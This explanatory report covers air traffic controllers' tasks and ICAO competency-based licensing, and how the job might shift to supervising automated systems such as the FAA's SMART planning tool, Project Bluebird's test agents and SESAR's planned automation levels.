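# From controlling aircraft to supervising AI: the changing job and competency standards of air traffic controllers

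## What does an air traffic controller do, and what does it take to be licensed?

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft safely apart and moving. They work for air navigation service providers, the organisations that run air traffic control in a given area, such as NATS in the UK. They watch the traffic, work out which aircraft will come too close to one another, and tell the pilots what to do. Under research programmes and official plans, automated systems, some of them using AI, would do part of this work, and controllers would supervise, check and take over when something goes wrong. How much this would change the job depends on what controllers do now and what they must show before they are allowed to work alone.

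Tower controllers manage the runway and its surroundings, approach controllers handle arrivals and departures around an airport, and area (or en-route) controllers handle aircraft that are climbing, cruising or beginning to descend. According to *The Area Controller*, an entry in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, tower and approach controllers mostly sequence aircraft for the runway, while area controllers mostly find and resolve conflicts, which are predicted situations in which two aircraft would come closer than the rules allow.

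An area control centre divides its airspace into sectors, each normally run by a team of two. The executive controller talks to the aircraft and keeps them apart. The planner controller looks further ahead and agrees with neighbouring sectors how each flight will enter and leave. Sometimes one person does both jobs. *A Roadmap for Transforming Traditional ATCO Teams into Collaborative Human-Machine Teams* gives the average load in a conventional sector as 10 to 15 aircraft at a time.

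### Two aircraft on crossing routes

Two airliners, for example, are at 35,000 feet, each flying at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. One is heading east and the other north, and their routes cross inside the sector. The eastbound aircraft is 40 miles from the crossing point and the northbound one is 44.

En-route controllers must usually keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or at least 1,000 feet apart vertically. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) gives these figures for NATS's basic training course. Two airliners flying straight at each other at cruising speed would close a 5-nautical-mile gap in under 20 seconds.

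Our two aircraft are at the same level, so they must be separated horizontally. When the eastbound aircraft reaches the crossing point, the northbound one will be 4 miles short of it. By the rules of thumb in SKYbrary's *Vectoring Geometry*, when two aircraft fly at equal speed on tracks 90 degrees apart, the gap shrinks by about another 30 percent after the first one crosses, so a controller needs 7.2 miles at the crossing point to keep 5 throughout. Our pair will come within about 2.8 miles of each other, which is a conflict because it is less than 5.

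The executive finds conflicts by scanning. SKYbrary describes a loop in which the controller looks at each aircraft for a second or two, moves to the next, and tries never to leave one unattended for more than a minute. The controller repeats this loop for one or two hours until the next break, restarting it after each interruption from a phone call or radio message. Finck lists three kinds of warning tool: a medium-term one that looks up to 20 or 30 minutes ahead, a tactical one that looks 5 to 8 minutes ahead and shows whether a given instruction would clear the conflict, and a last-resort alert with a minute or two to spare. Controllers do not trust every warning. *Trustworthy AI* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2025), a study of UK controllers at work, quotes one who said that at least half of the conflicts a tool had flagged were never conflicts, and that the skill lay in weeding them out.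 Spotting a conflict is arguably the hardest part of the job. *Conflict Detection*, another reference article on en-route work, describes solving it as fairly straightforward once the controller has found it.

SKYbrary's *Conflict Solving* describes several ways to resolve this conflict and the drawbacks of each. The executive controller could move one aircraft up or down 1,000 feet for a few minutes if that level is free, but cruising airliners often can't climb any higher, and descending wastes fuel. Slowing the northbound aircraft would disturb its flight least, but it takes time to work. A 30-knot reduction adds a mile of separation every two minutes, so in the five minutes left it would add 2.5 miles, leaving the gap at the crossing point just short of the 7.2 miles needed. The same reduction made ten minutes before the crossing would have been more than enough.

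The remaining option is a vector, an instruction to fly a particular heading. If the northbound aircraft turns 10 degrees left, towards the other aircraft's current position, it will pass behind it, with about 8 miles between them at the closest point. A 10-degree right turn would bring the two within about 2.4 miles of each other, half a minute later than if the aircraft had not turned, even though turning away looks safer.

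The executive radios the left turn. This is a clearance, an instruction or permission from air traffic control to an aircraft. Finding conflicts expected in the next few minutes and resolving them by issuing clearances is called tactical control. The pilot reads the instruction back. The executive checks the read-back, enters the new heading into the system and checks on the next few scans that the aircraft is turning. When it has passed behind the other aircraft, the executive tells the pilot to resume the planned route.

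The planner works further ahead than the executive. The medium-term tool may have shown this pair 15 minutes earlier, and the planner could have asked the previous sector to send one of them in at a different level, which would have prevented the conflict. Now the planner checks where the turn will take the northbound aircraft. If it can't leave the sector on the terms already agreed, the planner phones the next sector and agrees new ones. Procter and Rouncefield found that UK controllers consider it "bad" controlling to hand over an aircraft in any way other than the one agreed. The planner also watches the same traffic as the executive, as a backup.

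### Why "apart" is not enough

Controllers aim for more than the minimum. They try to *ensure* separation, which means leaving aircraft on clearances that will keep them apart even without further instructions.

Suppose a pilot asks to climb through the level of an aircraft that is crossing ahead. Instructors at NATS teach controllers to clear the climbing aircraft to a level 1,000 feet below the other one, wait until their tracks have safely diverged, and then approve the rest of the climb. This takes an extra radio call and some fuel, but it keeps the two aircraft 1,000 feet apart if the radio fails halfway through. An executive controller who judges that the climb will be over in time could approve all of it at once, and would usually be right. However, that plan relies on the aircraft's climb rate, the wind and the pilot's prompt response, and somebody has to notice and step in if any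 of these differs from what was expected.

Carvell and colleagues describe this fail-safe habit as the basis of all the controlling technique on the course, and instructors mark accordingly. A trainee who never breaches the minimum during an exercise can still get a poor grade for safety, because a single perceived safety error often lowers the mark severely. Controllers also try to give few instructions and avoid delays, but only once the traffic is safe.

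### From classroom to licence

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, sets the minimum worldwide requirements for a controller's licence. A licence carries one or more of six ratings, each for a type of control: aerodrome control, approach control with and without surveillance such as radar, area control with and without surveillance, and precision radar approach. Applicants must know air law, meteorology, navigation, aircraft performance, equipment, human performance and operating procedures. They must also complete an approved course and at least three months of on-the-job training.

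ICAO's *Manual on Air Traffic Controller Competency-based Training and Assessment* (Doc 10056, 2016) divides training into three phases. The first, initial training, takes place in classrooms and simulators. It has a basic stage, which everyone takes, and a rating stage for the chosen type of control. At the end, the trainee may hold a student licence, which does not allow them to work alone.

At NATS, the basic stage of training for future area controllers lasts five months. Alongside lectures, trainees work through about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, with staff playing the pilots over the radio. According to Carvell and colleagues, instructors grade them in six areas: safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication and "human factors", which includes attitude and resilience after a mistake.

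Unit training follows, at the control centre or tower where the trainee will work. It starts with local airspace, procedures and equipment, often in a simulator that copies the real position. Then the trainee controls live traffic while a qualified instructor sits alongside, ready to take over. Those who pass get a licence entry, called a unit endorsement in Europe, that allows them to work on particular sectors at that unit. A controller who moves to another centre, or to unfamiliar sectors in the same one, has to go through unit training again. The unit can shorten the course to reflect what they already know, but the final standard stays the same.

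Continuation training lasts for the rest of a controller's career, and controllers must also work minimum hours on position to stay current. Refresher courses cover situations they rarely meet in ordinary work, such as emergencies, radio failures and degraded equipment. Conversion training prepares them for a change in systems or procedures. ICAO advises that whoever assesses the safety of the change should decide whether it needs a full course or just a briefing, and that course designers should ask what controllers will have to unlearn. For instance, a controller who has spent years asking pilots for information over the radio has to get used to reading it off the screen.

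The time it takes to qualify varies too much to give a single figure. Basic training takes five months and live practice at least three, which makes eight months before counting the rating course or any delays. Beyond that, the length depends on the trainee and the sector. ICAO expects trainees to advance when they meet the standard for their current stage, and lets each unit decide what happens to those who run out of time. A unit might allow another 50 hours or no extra time.

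### The ten competencies

Older training schemes tended to count hours and subjects, while competency-based training starts from what a good controller can be seen to do. A competency is a combination of knowledge, skills and attitudes needed to perform a task to a set standard. Adopting this approach is optional, but an organisation that does so must start from the generic list of competencies in ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* (2020). ICAO's manual Doc 10056, published in a second edition in 2022, explains how to use the list.

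| Competency | What it asks of the controller |
|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Understand the traffic now and foresee what comes next |
| Traffic and capacity management | Keep the flow safe, orderly and efficient, and warn pilots of hazards |
| Separation and conflict resolution | Deal with potential conflicts and keep aircraft apart |
| Communication | Get messages across in any operational situation |
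| Coordination | Make arrangements with other control positions and anyone else affected |
| Management of non-routine situations | Spot and handle emergencies, unusual events and failing equipment |
| Problem solving and decision making | Find solutions to threats and carry them out |
| Self-management | Take charge of one's own performance and keep learning |
| Workload management | Put tasks in order and finish them in time with the help available |
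| Teamwork | Work as a member of a team |

These are broad headings, and an assessor could argue about them all day. So ICAO attaches observable behaviours to each. For separation and conflict resolution there are nine. The controller:

1. detects possible conflicts;
2. picks a suitable method of separation;
3. applies the right separation and spacing;
4. gives clearances that keep aircraft separated;
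5. gives clearances that resolve conflicts;
6. settles conflicts with neighbouring sectors or units where needed;
7. watches whether the action is working;
8. changes it if it is not;
9. restores separation as soon as possible if aircraft have come too close.

Turning the northbound airliner called for most of these in a couple of minutes, in roughly this order.

### Fitting the framework to a unit

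The generic list has to suit both a radar centre controlling the airspace above a busy capital and a tower at a small airfield without radar, so each training body makes its own version, which its regulator must approve. ICAO's 2016 manual divides this process into five steps and illustrates it with Wondertree, an invented approach unit in the mountains that handles between 10 and 25 aircraft an hour.

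The designers first analyse the need for training and write a specification that covers the purpose of the course, the tasks the controller will carry out, the airspace and traffic, the equipment, the applicable regulations, and the emergencies the trainee has to experience.

In the second step, design, the designers use that specification to turn the generic framework into an adapted competency model. They normally keep all ten competencies and need a clear reason to drop or add one, but the behaviours are easier to change. At Wondertree, "Monitors the status of the ATC systems and equipment" becomes monitoring the unit's voice communication system, its instrument landing system and a named radio beacon. If a unit lacks a tool, the designers remove the behaviour that relies on it. They then add standards, mostly by referring to the local operations manual and the agreements with neighbouring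 units, and set the conditions in which trainees must perform. Wondertree's trainees must perform at every traffic level up to the sector's maximum, in all typical weather, with no help from an instructor. They may demonstrate how they would handle a total surveillance failure in a simulator.

Design also covers the assessment and training plans. The designers compare what trainees can already do with what the job requires, write a syllabus to fill the gap, and set interim standards if the course is long. An evidence guide describes each standard in terms an assessor can use. Early on, a trainee may scan well in light traffic but miss parts of the screen when it gets busy; by the end, the trainee must scan well at every traffic level. In ICAO's example for an en-route unit, trainees complete at least 30 practice assessments with feedback, then must be judged competent in six out of ten consecutive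 formal assessments and pass written and oral exams.

The remaining steps are to prepare the materials, run the course, and evaluate it using feedback from trainees, instructors and assessors.

All of this assumes a person controls the traffic directly. The 2020 framework contains 96 observable behaviours, and six of them begin with the controller issuing clearances. Several others cover using the available tools, checking system inputs and noticing when a system has degraded. None involves judging whether a machine's clearance is a good one, or taking traffic back from a machine. ICAO describes the framework as independent of the equipment in use and of how people at a working position divide the tasks. Much of it would carry over to someone supervising a machine, who still needs situational awareness and has to handle emergencies.

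Assessment would be harder to carry over. An instructor can't see a trainee thinking, and ICAO concedes that an orderly line of arrivals might come from good planning or from luck. It therefore has instructors watch the trainee produce orderly lines repeatedly, until luck is no longer a plausible explanation. This works because the trainee is controlling the traffic. If a machine issues the clearances, a controller who understands the traffic perfectly may look much the same to an instructor as one who has stopped paying attention. A provider could add supervision behaviours to its own competency model, since ICAO presents its lists as open-ended, but it would have to write them itself and persuade its regulator to approve them.

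## Which controlling tasks can AI do today?

Software can help with a conflict between aircraft by warning, advising or deciding. A warning tool predicts flight paths and flags any pair of aircraft that may come too close. An advisory tool also suggests a solution, which a person accepts or rejects. A deciding tool would choose the clearance and issue it without human approval.

Only warning tools are in everyday use for keeping aircraft apart. Carvell and colleagues write that existing systems flag possible conflicts and predict flight paths but don't suggest what to do. The tactical tool that shows whether an instruction would clear a conflict comes close to giving advice, but the controller still has to think of the instruction. Among tools that decide what to do, the closest to service is ARGOS, a prototype that uses hand-written rules, from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management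 organisation.

Controllers are starting to get advisory tools for purposes other than separation. In the Shanwick area over the eastern North Atlantic, NATS is trialling a way to avoid long-lasting vapour trails, which warm the climate. Google's AI models forecast where the trails will form, and controllers can move a flight up or down by as much as 2,000 feet to avoid those areas. Aero Corner's *The UK Just Launched the World's First Airspace-Scale Contrail Avoidance Trial* reports that the trial covers 20 to 40 days in each of two winters, for seven or eight hours at quieter times. Imperial College London will assess the results independently, according to The National's *Flight path changes aim to cut planes' climate-warming contrails* (2026).

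### SMART, the American planning tool

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, has introduced a much larger advisory tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories). Its users are traffic managers, who plan the flow of flights across the country, not the controllers who separate aircraft.

The FAA announced the contract in June 2026 in a press release, *MODERN SKIES* (2026). It went to Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company that already sold route-planning software to airlines. *FAA Picks ASI For Air Traffic Management Software* (Ryan, 2026) puts the contract's value at $875 million over 12 years. The contract also covers Flow Management Data and Services, which will replace the system that the FAA's national command centre uses to balance traffic against capacity. SMART is an added capability within this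 new system. Two months earlier, CBS News had reported that the AI software might cost $6 billion to $10 billion (*Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*).

SMART uses about 200 data streams, including airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and controller staffing, to predict where congestion will build up. Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, describes it as predictive AI and machine learning, not the generative AI behind chatbots.

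Suppose a storm will close several routes at five in the afternoon and push too many flights into the next sector. SMART might suggest a different route or departure time for some of them. FAA specialists in Washington review the suggestion and pass it to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which sends it to the relevant air traffic control facility. The managers there decide whether to act on it, according to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*. SMART would not help resolve a conflict like the one between the two crossing airliners. At most, it might have reduced the traffic in their sector beforehand.

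US officials say AI will not replace controllers. Asked about it in April 2026, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told CBS News "hell no". At the launch in September, he said a human would always manage American airspace, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. Phillip Buckendorf, who runs Air Space Intelligence, said in an NPR interview carried in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that the machine does the computation and the traffic manager decides.

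Officials caused some of the confusion. In April remarks quoted by Travel Tomorrow, Duffy said a controller would get a notice suggesting a slight change to a flight path, which would remove a conflict up to two hours ahead. That sounds like a tool for controllers, but in the version the FAA launched, the suggestions go to traffic managers first.

The FAA introduced SMART on 21 September at the three main airports around Washington, D.C. TechSpot's *Air traffic control assisted by AI could arrive* had reported a plan to roll the software out over one to two years. On 10 November, the FAA extended it to all 22 of the country's en-route centres. By then, it said, SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day across the three airports, and a total saving of about 30 hours of flying. The FAA's figures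 don't include how many suggestions its staff turned down, which would be a better measure of the quality of the advice.

Most of the criticism concerns how the FAA introduced the tool. The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, said it had taken no part in the design, testing or implementation, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). Don Beyer, a congressman whose Virginia district includes one of the three airports, accused the FAA of using his constituents as guinea pigs. Graham reported in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (2026) that a conversation with the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, later eased some of Beyer's worries.

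Other members of Congress were not reassured, and in October more than two dozen asked the FAA to pause SMART. Their letter (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) cites reports that frontline safety staff had heard about the launch only days before it, or not at all. The lawmakers also raised the issue of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendation, especially when overworked. They asked whether controllers could override a SMART recommendation after their local managers had accepted it. That is a fair question even for a planning tool, because controllers have to handle whatever traffic the plan produces.

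The FAA expanded the system nationwide 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. On 24 November, 24 House Democrats wrote to the agency again. According to *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026), they said they had seen no substantive proof that the FAA had validated the system. They also asked about reports of retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace. Transportation officials told NewsNation that testing, staff training and assessments had come before the expansion.

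Three days after the expansion, the FAA stopped flights across the country for four hours, but SMART was not the cause. Bedford told a House committee that a contractor's technician in Arkansas had forced through the installation of a router, and that the resulting flood of messages had overloaded ageing copper lines, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026). The FAA also said that SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

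The latest account of SMART's status comes from a House hearing on 1 December. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that the FAA was still validating the tool with airlines, which use it to find better routes for the flight plans they file. Bedford said the FAA had expanded it because airspace users wanted to try it on routes outside the capital region. He thought SMART could have helped planners route flights around a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed and forced 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. He named no benchmarks when a congressman asked which ones would show that the tool was ready to expand.

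Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee, does not accept that SMART leaves controllers' procedures unchanged, because aviation unions have told lawmakers that it changes them. But the maker and the FAA describe the same division of work, as does Dave Riley, a retired controller who thinks the FAA has oversold the tool. Riley told NPR that people will still keep the aircraft apart. If all three are right, even a year of SMART running without errors would not be evidence that software can do a controller's job.

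### Sending machines through the trainee course

Better evidence on that comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The project's researchers have built a digital twin of UK airspace, a detailed simulation that they calibrate with real flight records. In it, AI agents watch the simulated traffic and issue clearances themselves.

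Many researchers have built programs that resolve conflicts in simulation. Carvell and colleagues argue that most such studies simplify the job so much that success in them means little. They put their agents through the basic course that NATS gives trainee area controllers, and called the result Machine Basic Training.

Instructors on the human course assess trainees on 39 objectives in practical exercises. The researchers held 15 workshops over a year with working controllers and instructors to decide which of these objectives an agent should attempt. Developers can run an agent through the practice exercises as often as they like, but the exam exercises stay hidden, as they do from human trainees.

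The exam consists of three 30-minute simulations. An instructor watches each run and writes a report, grading every competency on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor then reads the three reports together and rates each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. An agent passes only if every competency is satisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark, so the assessor can forgive an isolated slip, but an agent that repeats a flaw in technique will probably fail.

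Two agents took the exam in January 2025. Neither had learned to control traffic by trial and error, and neither is a language model.

Hawk follows a decision tree of hand-written rules, which its developers drew from interviews with experts, discussions with instructors and the training materials. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another is meant to shorten each flight's path and the time it spends below its cruising level.

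Falcon is an optimiser that represents each aircraft's plan as a series of waypoints with a level at each one. An evolutionary algorithm generates many variations of these plans, keeps the better ones and varies them again. The aim is to find a set of plans that is safe and efficient and delivers every aircraft to the next sector as agreed.

Hawk's developers revised it after the first exam, and it sat another in August 2025.

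| Agent and exam | Coordination | Planning | Controlling | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Falcon, January 2025 | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |

The January grades reflect how the developers built each agent. Falcon did well at coordination because its designers required every plan to meet the agreed exit conditions. It scored lower than Hawk on controlling because it chose highly optimised paths over the orderly, repeatable techniques that instructors teach. Hawk's solutions looked more familiar, but it let three aircraft miss their exit levels, one of them by enough to involve two other sectors.

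In CANSO's interview *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon, who leads the work at NATS, gave another reason for the first failures. One agent was too slow to run in real time with an instructor watching, so the team limited how far ahead it could plan. With that limit, it responded quickly but struggled with long-term planning. Cannon blamed a shortage of processing power and thought the underlying design was sound.

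Before August, Hawk's developers changed its rules to look for conflicts earlier, move aircraft into position sooner and give priority to exit levels. Every aircraft then left at the agreed level, and the assessor noted forward planning that had been missing before. It is less clear how far this improvement would carry over to new traffic. Carvell and colleagues describe only one set of three exam exercises, so Hawk may have retaken the same three after its developers had read detailed reports on its mistakes in them.

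### No loss of separation, and still unsafe

Neither agent let any two aircraft come closer than the minimum separation, but the instructors failed both on safety because the course also requires trainees to *ensure* separation. To do that, a trainee must issue clearances that would remain safe even if no others followed.

The assessor recorded no losses of separation for Falcon but noted several situations in which it had not ensured safety. For Hawk, the assessor noted six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe clearance, for which the agent issued the necessary headings only afterwards. An agent can easily make this kind of mistake if it relies on its own prediction and, for example, approves a whole climb at once.

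Both agents would have received a perfect safety score in a study that counted only losses of separation. The human graders are therefore the most useful feature of the Bluebird exam, but relying on them raises the question of whether they agree with one another.

Carvell and colleagues tested how well instructors agree when scoring controlling performance. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs of about 30 minutes, some by human trainees and some by agents. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 for none to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.64, and the average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59. Both were well above the values from randomly shuffled scores. Instructors were about as consistent when grading agents as when grading trainees.

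Agreement at this level is enough to tell a strong run from a weak one, but two instructors could still differ over a borderline case, and each agent's result rests on only three runs. Hawk's safety grade does not look borderline, given seven separate criticisms.

The researchers also tested whether the digital twin matched the college's simulator. They replayed trainees' clearances from the simulator in the twin and compared the flight paths. On average, aircraft ended up within about a quarter of a nautical mile and 40 feet of where the college simulator had put them. In each exercise, fewer than 8 percent went beyond the limits that instructors considered harmless, and the team checked those by hand.

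### What the exam left out

The agents sent their instructions to the simulator as computer commands, so the examiners did not grade radio communication. They did not grade human factors either. The test covered only part of coordination, because the researchers had fixed in advance the terms for handing over each aircraft. An agent had to meet these terms but never had to negotiate new ones with a neighbouring sector, as a planner controller does by phone. The simulator kept the flight records up to date, and the researchers could switch off the wind if an agent couldn't handle it.

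The objectives examined do not cover emergencies or equipment failures, the situations in which a supervising controller would most want to know how the machine behaves.

The basic course is also only the first stage of a controller's training, followed by the rating course and unit training. Hawk passed three of the four competencies, and even an agent that passed all four would have shown less than a trainee has after five months.

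### Newer agents and the live trial

Those grades are more than a year old, and Project Bluebird has moved on to other designs. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Mallard, designed to address the weakness that made Hawk and Falcon fail. Mallard chooses from a list of standard solutions drawn from expert controllers and tests each one in the digital twin before committing to it.

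Every few seconds, Mallard simulates up to the next hour of traffic. It repeats the simulation with different winds and slower pilots, and also checks what would happen if radio contact failed and every aircraft followed its last clearance for 15 minutes. This is close to what instructors mean by ensuring separation. If a solution creates a conflict with a third aircraft, Mallard tries to solve that too, or goes back and picks another solution.

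Mallard chooses from far fewer options than a controller has today. Controllers normally give headings in steps of 5 degrees, which makes 72 directions, and there are about 20 levels between 20,000 and 40,000 feet. One aircraft therefore has well over a thousand combinations of heading and level, and two aircraft have about two million between them. Mallard assumes a future airspace in which aircraft follow fixed satellite-guided lanes 7 nautical miles apart, so it mostly has to choose a lane, a level and a speed.

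Kent and colleagues have so far reported only early tests of Mallard, which has no exam grades yet. In these tests, Mallard resolved conflicts in simplified scenarios, and UK controllers found that its behaviour matched their own reasoning.

Learned agents are further from operational use. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to control traffic by practising in simulation and receiving rewards for good results. Kent and colleagues give several reasons why this is hard to use for separating aircraft. The finished program's reasoning is hard to interpret, which makes the program difficult to verify. Developers often have to simplify the simulated world before training will work. The agents also tend to issue a stream of tiny corrections to heading or speed, which no pilot could follow over the radio. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic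 Control* (2026), from the same project, describes a method that merges such corrections into a single instruction. The published exam grades do not include a learned agent.

The simulator has developed faster than the agents. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes letting a controller inspect an agent's planned manoeuvres and take over individual aircraft, which is a small step towards testing supervision. NATS has already used a platform built on the digital twin to assess people applying to become controllers, in autumn 2025 (NATS, 2026).

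The next big test is a trial on live traffic in "shadow mode", which the project planned for 2026. Karp and Iannotta described the plan in the magazine *Aerospace America* before the first exams had finished shaping the agents. Flight data would travel one way, from the operations room at Swanwick in southern England to the digital twin. An agent would control digital copies of the aircraft while human controllers handled the real ones, and researchers would compare the two.

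The team had already rehearsed with recorded flights. An agent controlled the airspace between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London, while human controllers handled the layer above and then commented on the agent's work. The Turing Institute called the results promising, but said that an autonomous controller would "rightly take a very long time to regulate" and that the project would look for nearer-term uses, such as advice to human controllers.

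Live data will make the test more realistic, but comparing the agent with human controllers will not be simple. Once the agent turns an aircraft that the human controller left alone, the digital copy no longer follows the real flight, and the agent's performance depends partly on how well the twin predicts winds, climb rates and pilots' reactions. NATS's March 2026 update on the project, *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace*, reported two engineering awards. NATS does not appear to have published any results from the live trial.

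## What would a controller do at each planned level of automation, and who would be responsible?

Europe's official plan for air traffic management (ATM), the European ATM Master Plan, would move control from people to machines in stages. It comes from the SESAR Joint Undertaking, a partnership that runs the European Union's research in this field. The plan's 2025 edition includes an *Automation roadmap* that defines five levels of automation, names a role for the controller at each level above 0, and matches every level to one on the AI scale of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

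| Level | What the automation does | Controller's role | Controller's authority | EASA AI level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers, analyses and presents information | No special name | Full | 1A |
| 1 | Shows the range of possible solutions | Enhanced decision-maker | Full | 1B |
| 2 | Proposes the best solution and carries it out once the controller approves | Director | Full | 2A |
| 3 | Chooses solutions and carries them out | Supervisor | Partial | 2B |
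| 4 | Handles everything silently within a predefined scope | Safeguarder | Limited | 3A |

The target for 2030 is level 0, with AI gradually introduced into supporting tasks. Europe is close to that now, since controllers get limited help from conflict tools and give most clearances by voice. The target for 2035 is level 2. The plan calls for level 4 in certain phases of flight by 2045, with lower levels taking over whenever conditions fall outside level 4's scope.

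These milestones skip levels 1 and 3. But a level 4 system drops back to level 3 whenever a controller intervenes, so the safeguarder of 2045 would also have to be a competent supervisor. The evidence falls well short of supporting the later targets. The roadmap's definition of full automation includes handling non-nominal situations, those outside normal operation, but the Bluebird exams did not cover emergencies or equipment failures.

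EASA ranks AI systems by how much human agency and oversight remains, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, lists the three main steps as human assistance, human-AI collaboration and advanced AI automation. Each step is divided into two levels, and the Master Plan uses the first five of the six.

EASA also defines AI broadly. Its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) covers expert systems and optimisation methods as well as machine learning, so Hawk, which uses hand-written rules, and Falcon, the optimiser, would probably both qualify. In 2023 EASA consulted on guidance for machine learning at its levels 1 and 2, which extend as far as the supervisor role in the Master Plan. It has since proposed rules on the trustworthiness of AI.

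### The crossing airliners at each level

The eastbound and northbound airliners from the earlier example show how the job changes. If nobody acts, they will be less than the required 5 miles apart in just under five minutes.

A 10-degree left turn by the northbound aircraft solves the problem, but only if the aircraft starts it within about three minutes. A 20-degree turn could start about a minute later and still work. The radio call, the read-back and the pilot's reaction all use up part of that time. The roadmap does not specify how much time a controller should have to step in, so these times, calculated from the geometry, have to serve as a guide.

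At level 0, the controller works as today. A tool may flag the pair, but the executive thinks of the turn, checks it and radios it. The executive has all three minutes if they spot the conflict now, and more if the planner caught it earlier.

At level 1, the display also shows which instructions would work. For example, it would mark a 10-degree left turn as safe and a 10-degree right turn as unsafe, and show whether the flight levels above and below are free. The controller still chooses and issues the clearance. To choose well, the controller has to know things the display may leave out, such as whether a heavy airliner can climb or what the next sector will accept. The controller has as much time as before but spends less of it searching for options.

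At level 2, the machine proposes the left turn. The controller approves it or substitutes another instruction, and the automation then sends the approved instruction "when due and if safe". The controller now judges whether a proposal is good enough rather than working out what to do, but judging it properly takes nearly as much knowledge of the traffic. A quick plausibility check could mislead the controller, because the left turn looks more dangerous than the right turn, which wouldn't work.

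The controller now has to read and judge the proposal within the three minutes. If the automation holds an approved instruction until it is due, the controller also has to remember what is waiting to go out. As at every level so far, the conflict remains unsolved if the controller does nothing.

At level 3, by contrast, the machine issues the turn unless the controller stops it. The controller's main decision also comes much earlier. In SESAR's plan, the controller, as supervisor, decides which aircraft the automation will guide, perhaps as each one enters the sector, before any conflict exists. With no particular turn to judge yet, the controller has to predict which flights the machine will handle badly, and so has to know its weaknesses as well as the traffic.

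After delegating, the controller oversees the result. Suppose a fault makes the machine turn the northbound aircraft 10 degrees right. A correction to 10 degrees left of the original track would then work for only about 100 seconds. A controller who scans as SKYbrary recommends may take up to a minute to look at that aircraft again, which leaves about 40 seconds to recognise the mistake, decide and get the pilot to turn. A sharper 40-degree left turn would work for another two minutes, so the situation is recoverable, but the controller has less time than if the machine had done nothing.

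SESAR would let the supervisor override the machine because a controller may have an operational understanding that the automation lacks. Much of that understanding is local, such as how pilots tend to route around storms over a particular mountain range. But the roadmap also expects controllers to cover wider areas, with their competence tied to operating the system instead of to specific sectors. As that happens, controllers will have less of the local knowledge that the machine lacks.

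### When the system leaves its limits

At level 4, the automation makes every decision without notifying the controller, as long as conditions stay within its scope. The two airliners cross safely, and the controller may never know there was a conflict. The controller's only remaining decision is when to take back control.

Suppose the system's scope assumes that aircraft follow their planned routes, and a line of storms has pilots asking to deviate. If the system detects that it is nearing its limits, it suggests a return to level 3 or lower. If that suggestion comes when the crossing pair is five minutes out, the controller has the same three minutes as before but no mental picture of the sector. Looking once at each of 15 aircraft takes about half a minute, and the controller must still find the conflicts, which is the hard part of the job. With 15 minutes' warning, the handover would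 be manageable. The time left to the controller therefore depends mostly on how early the system detects that it is nearing its limits.

The system may fail to recognise conditions outside its scope. The controller then has to notice that conditions have changed, with no clearance to judge and no alert to respond to. This takes different knowledge from separating aircraft. A safeguarder has to know exactly where the scope ends and watch the weather, communication links and traffic mix for signs that the system is operating outside it.

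The roadmap leaves it unclear how closely a safeguarder should be watching. It describes the system as operating autonomously "under the supervision of the human", but in its definition of level 4 the automation requests supervision only when it is outside its scope. Supervising continuously is a different job from being on call, and the difference would matter a great deal to an investigator asking why nobody noticed a fault.

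Any intervention also returns the system to level 3. A safeguarder who overrules one odd-looking clearance has to supervise the system again, which may discourage them from acting on small doubts.

### The industry's case for supervisors

The employers base their case on growth. In 2021 the Civil Air Navigation Services Organisation (CANSO), the trade body for air navigation service providers, set up the Complete Air Traffic System (CATS) Global Council, a group of more than 80 organisations. The council published its plan for the airspace of 2045 in April 2025.

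CANSO's *Air Traffic Management*, a paper for ICAO's 2025 Assembly, argues that air traffic will more than double by 2045, while drones, air taxis and space vehicles will also need room. Its plan starts with shared digital data. The second phase automates the detection and resolution of conflicts and turns controllers into "strategic airspace managers". The third extends automated separation to every kind of aircraft.

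CANSO's magazine article *New skills for the next generation* warns that the volume and complexity of decisions will soon exceed what people can process. It quotes Miguel Villegas, who directs the training school of the Spanish provider Skyway, as saying that each extra 1 percent of traffic in Europe brings 5 percent more delay.

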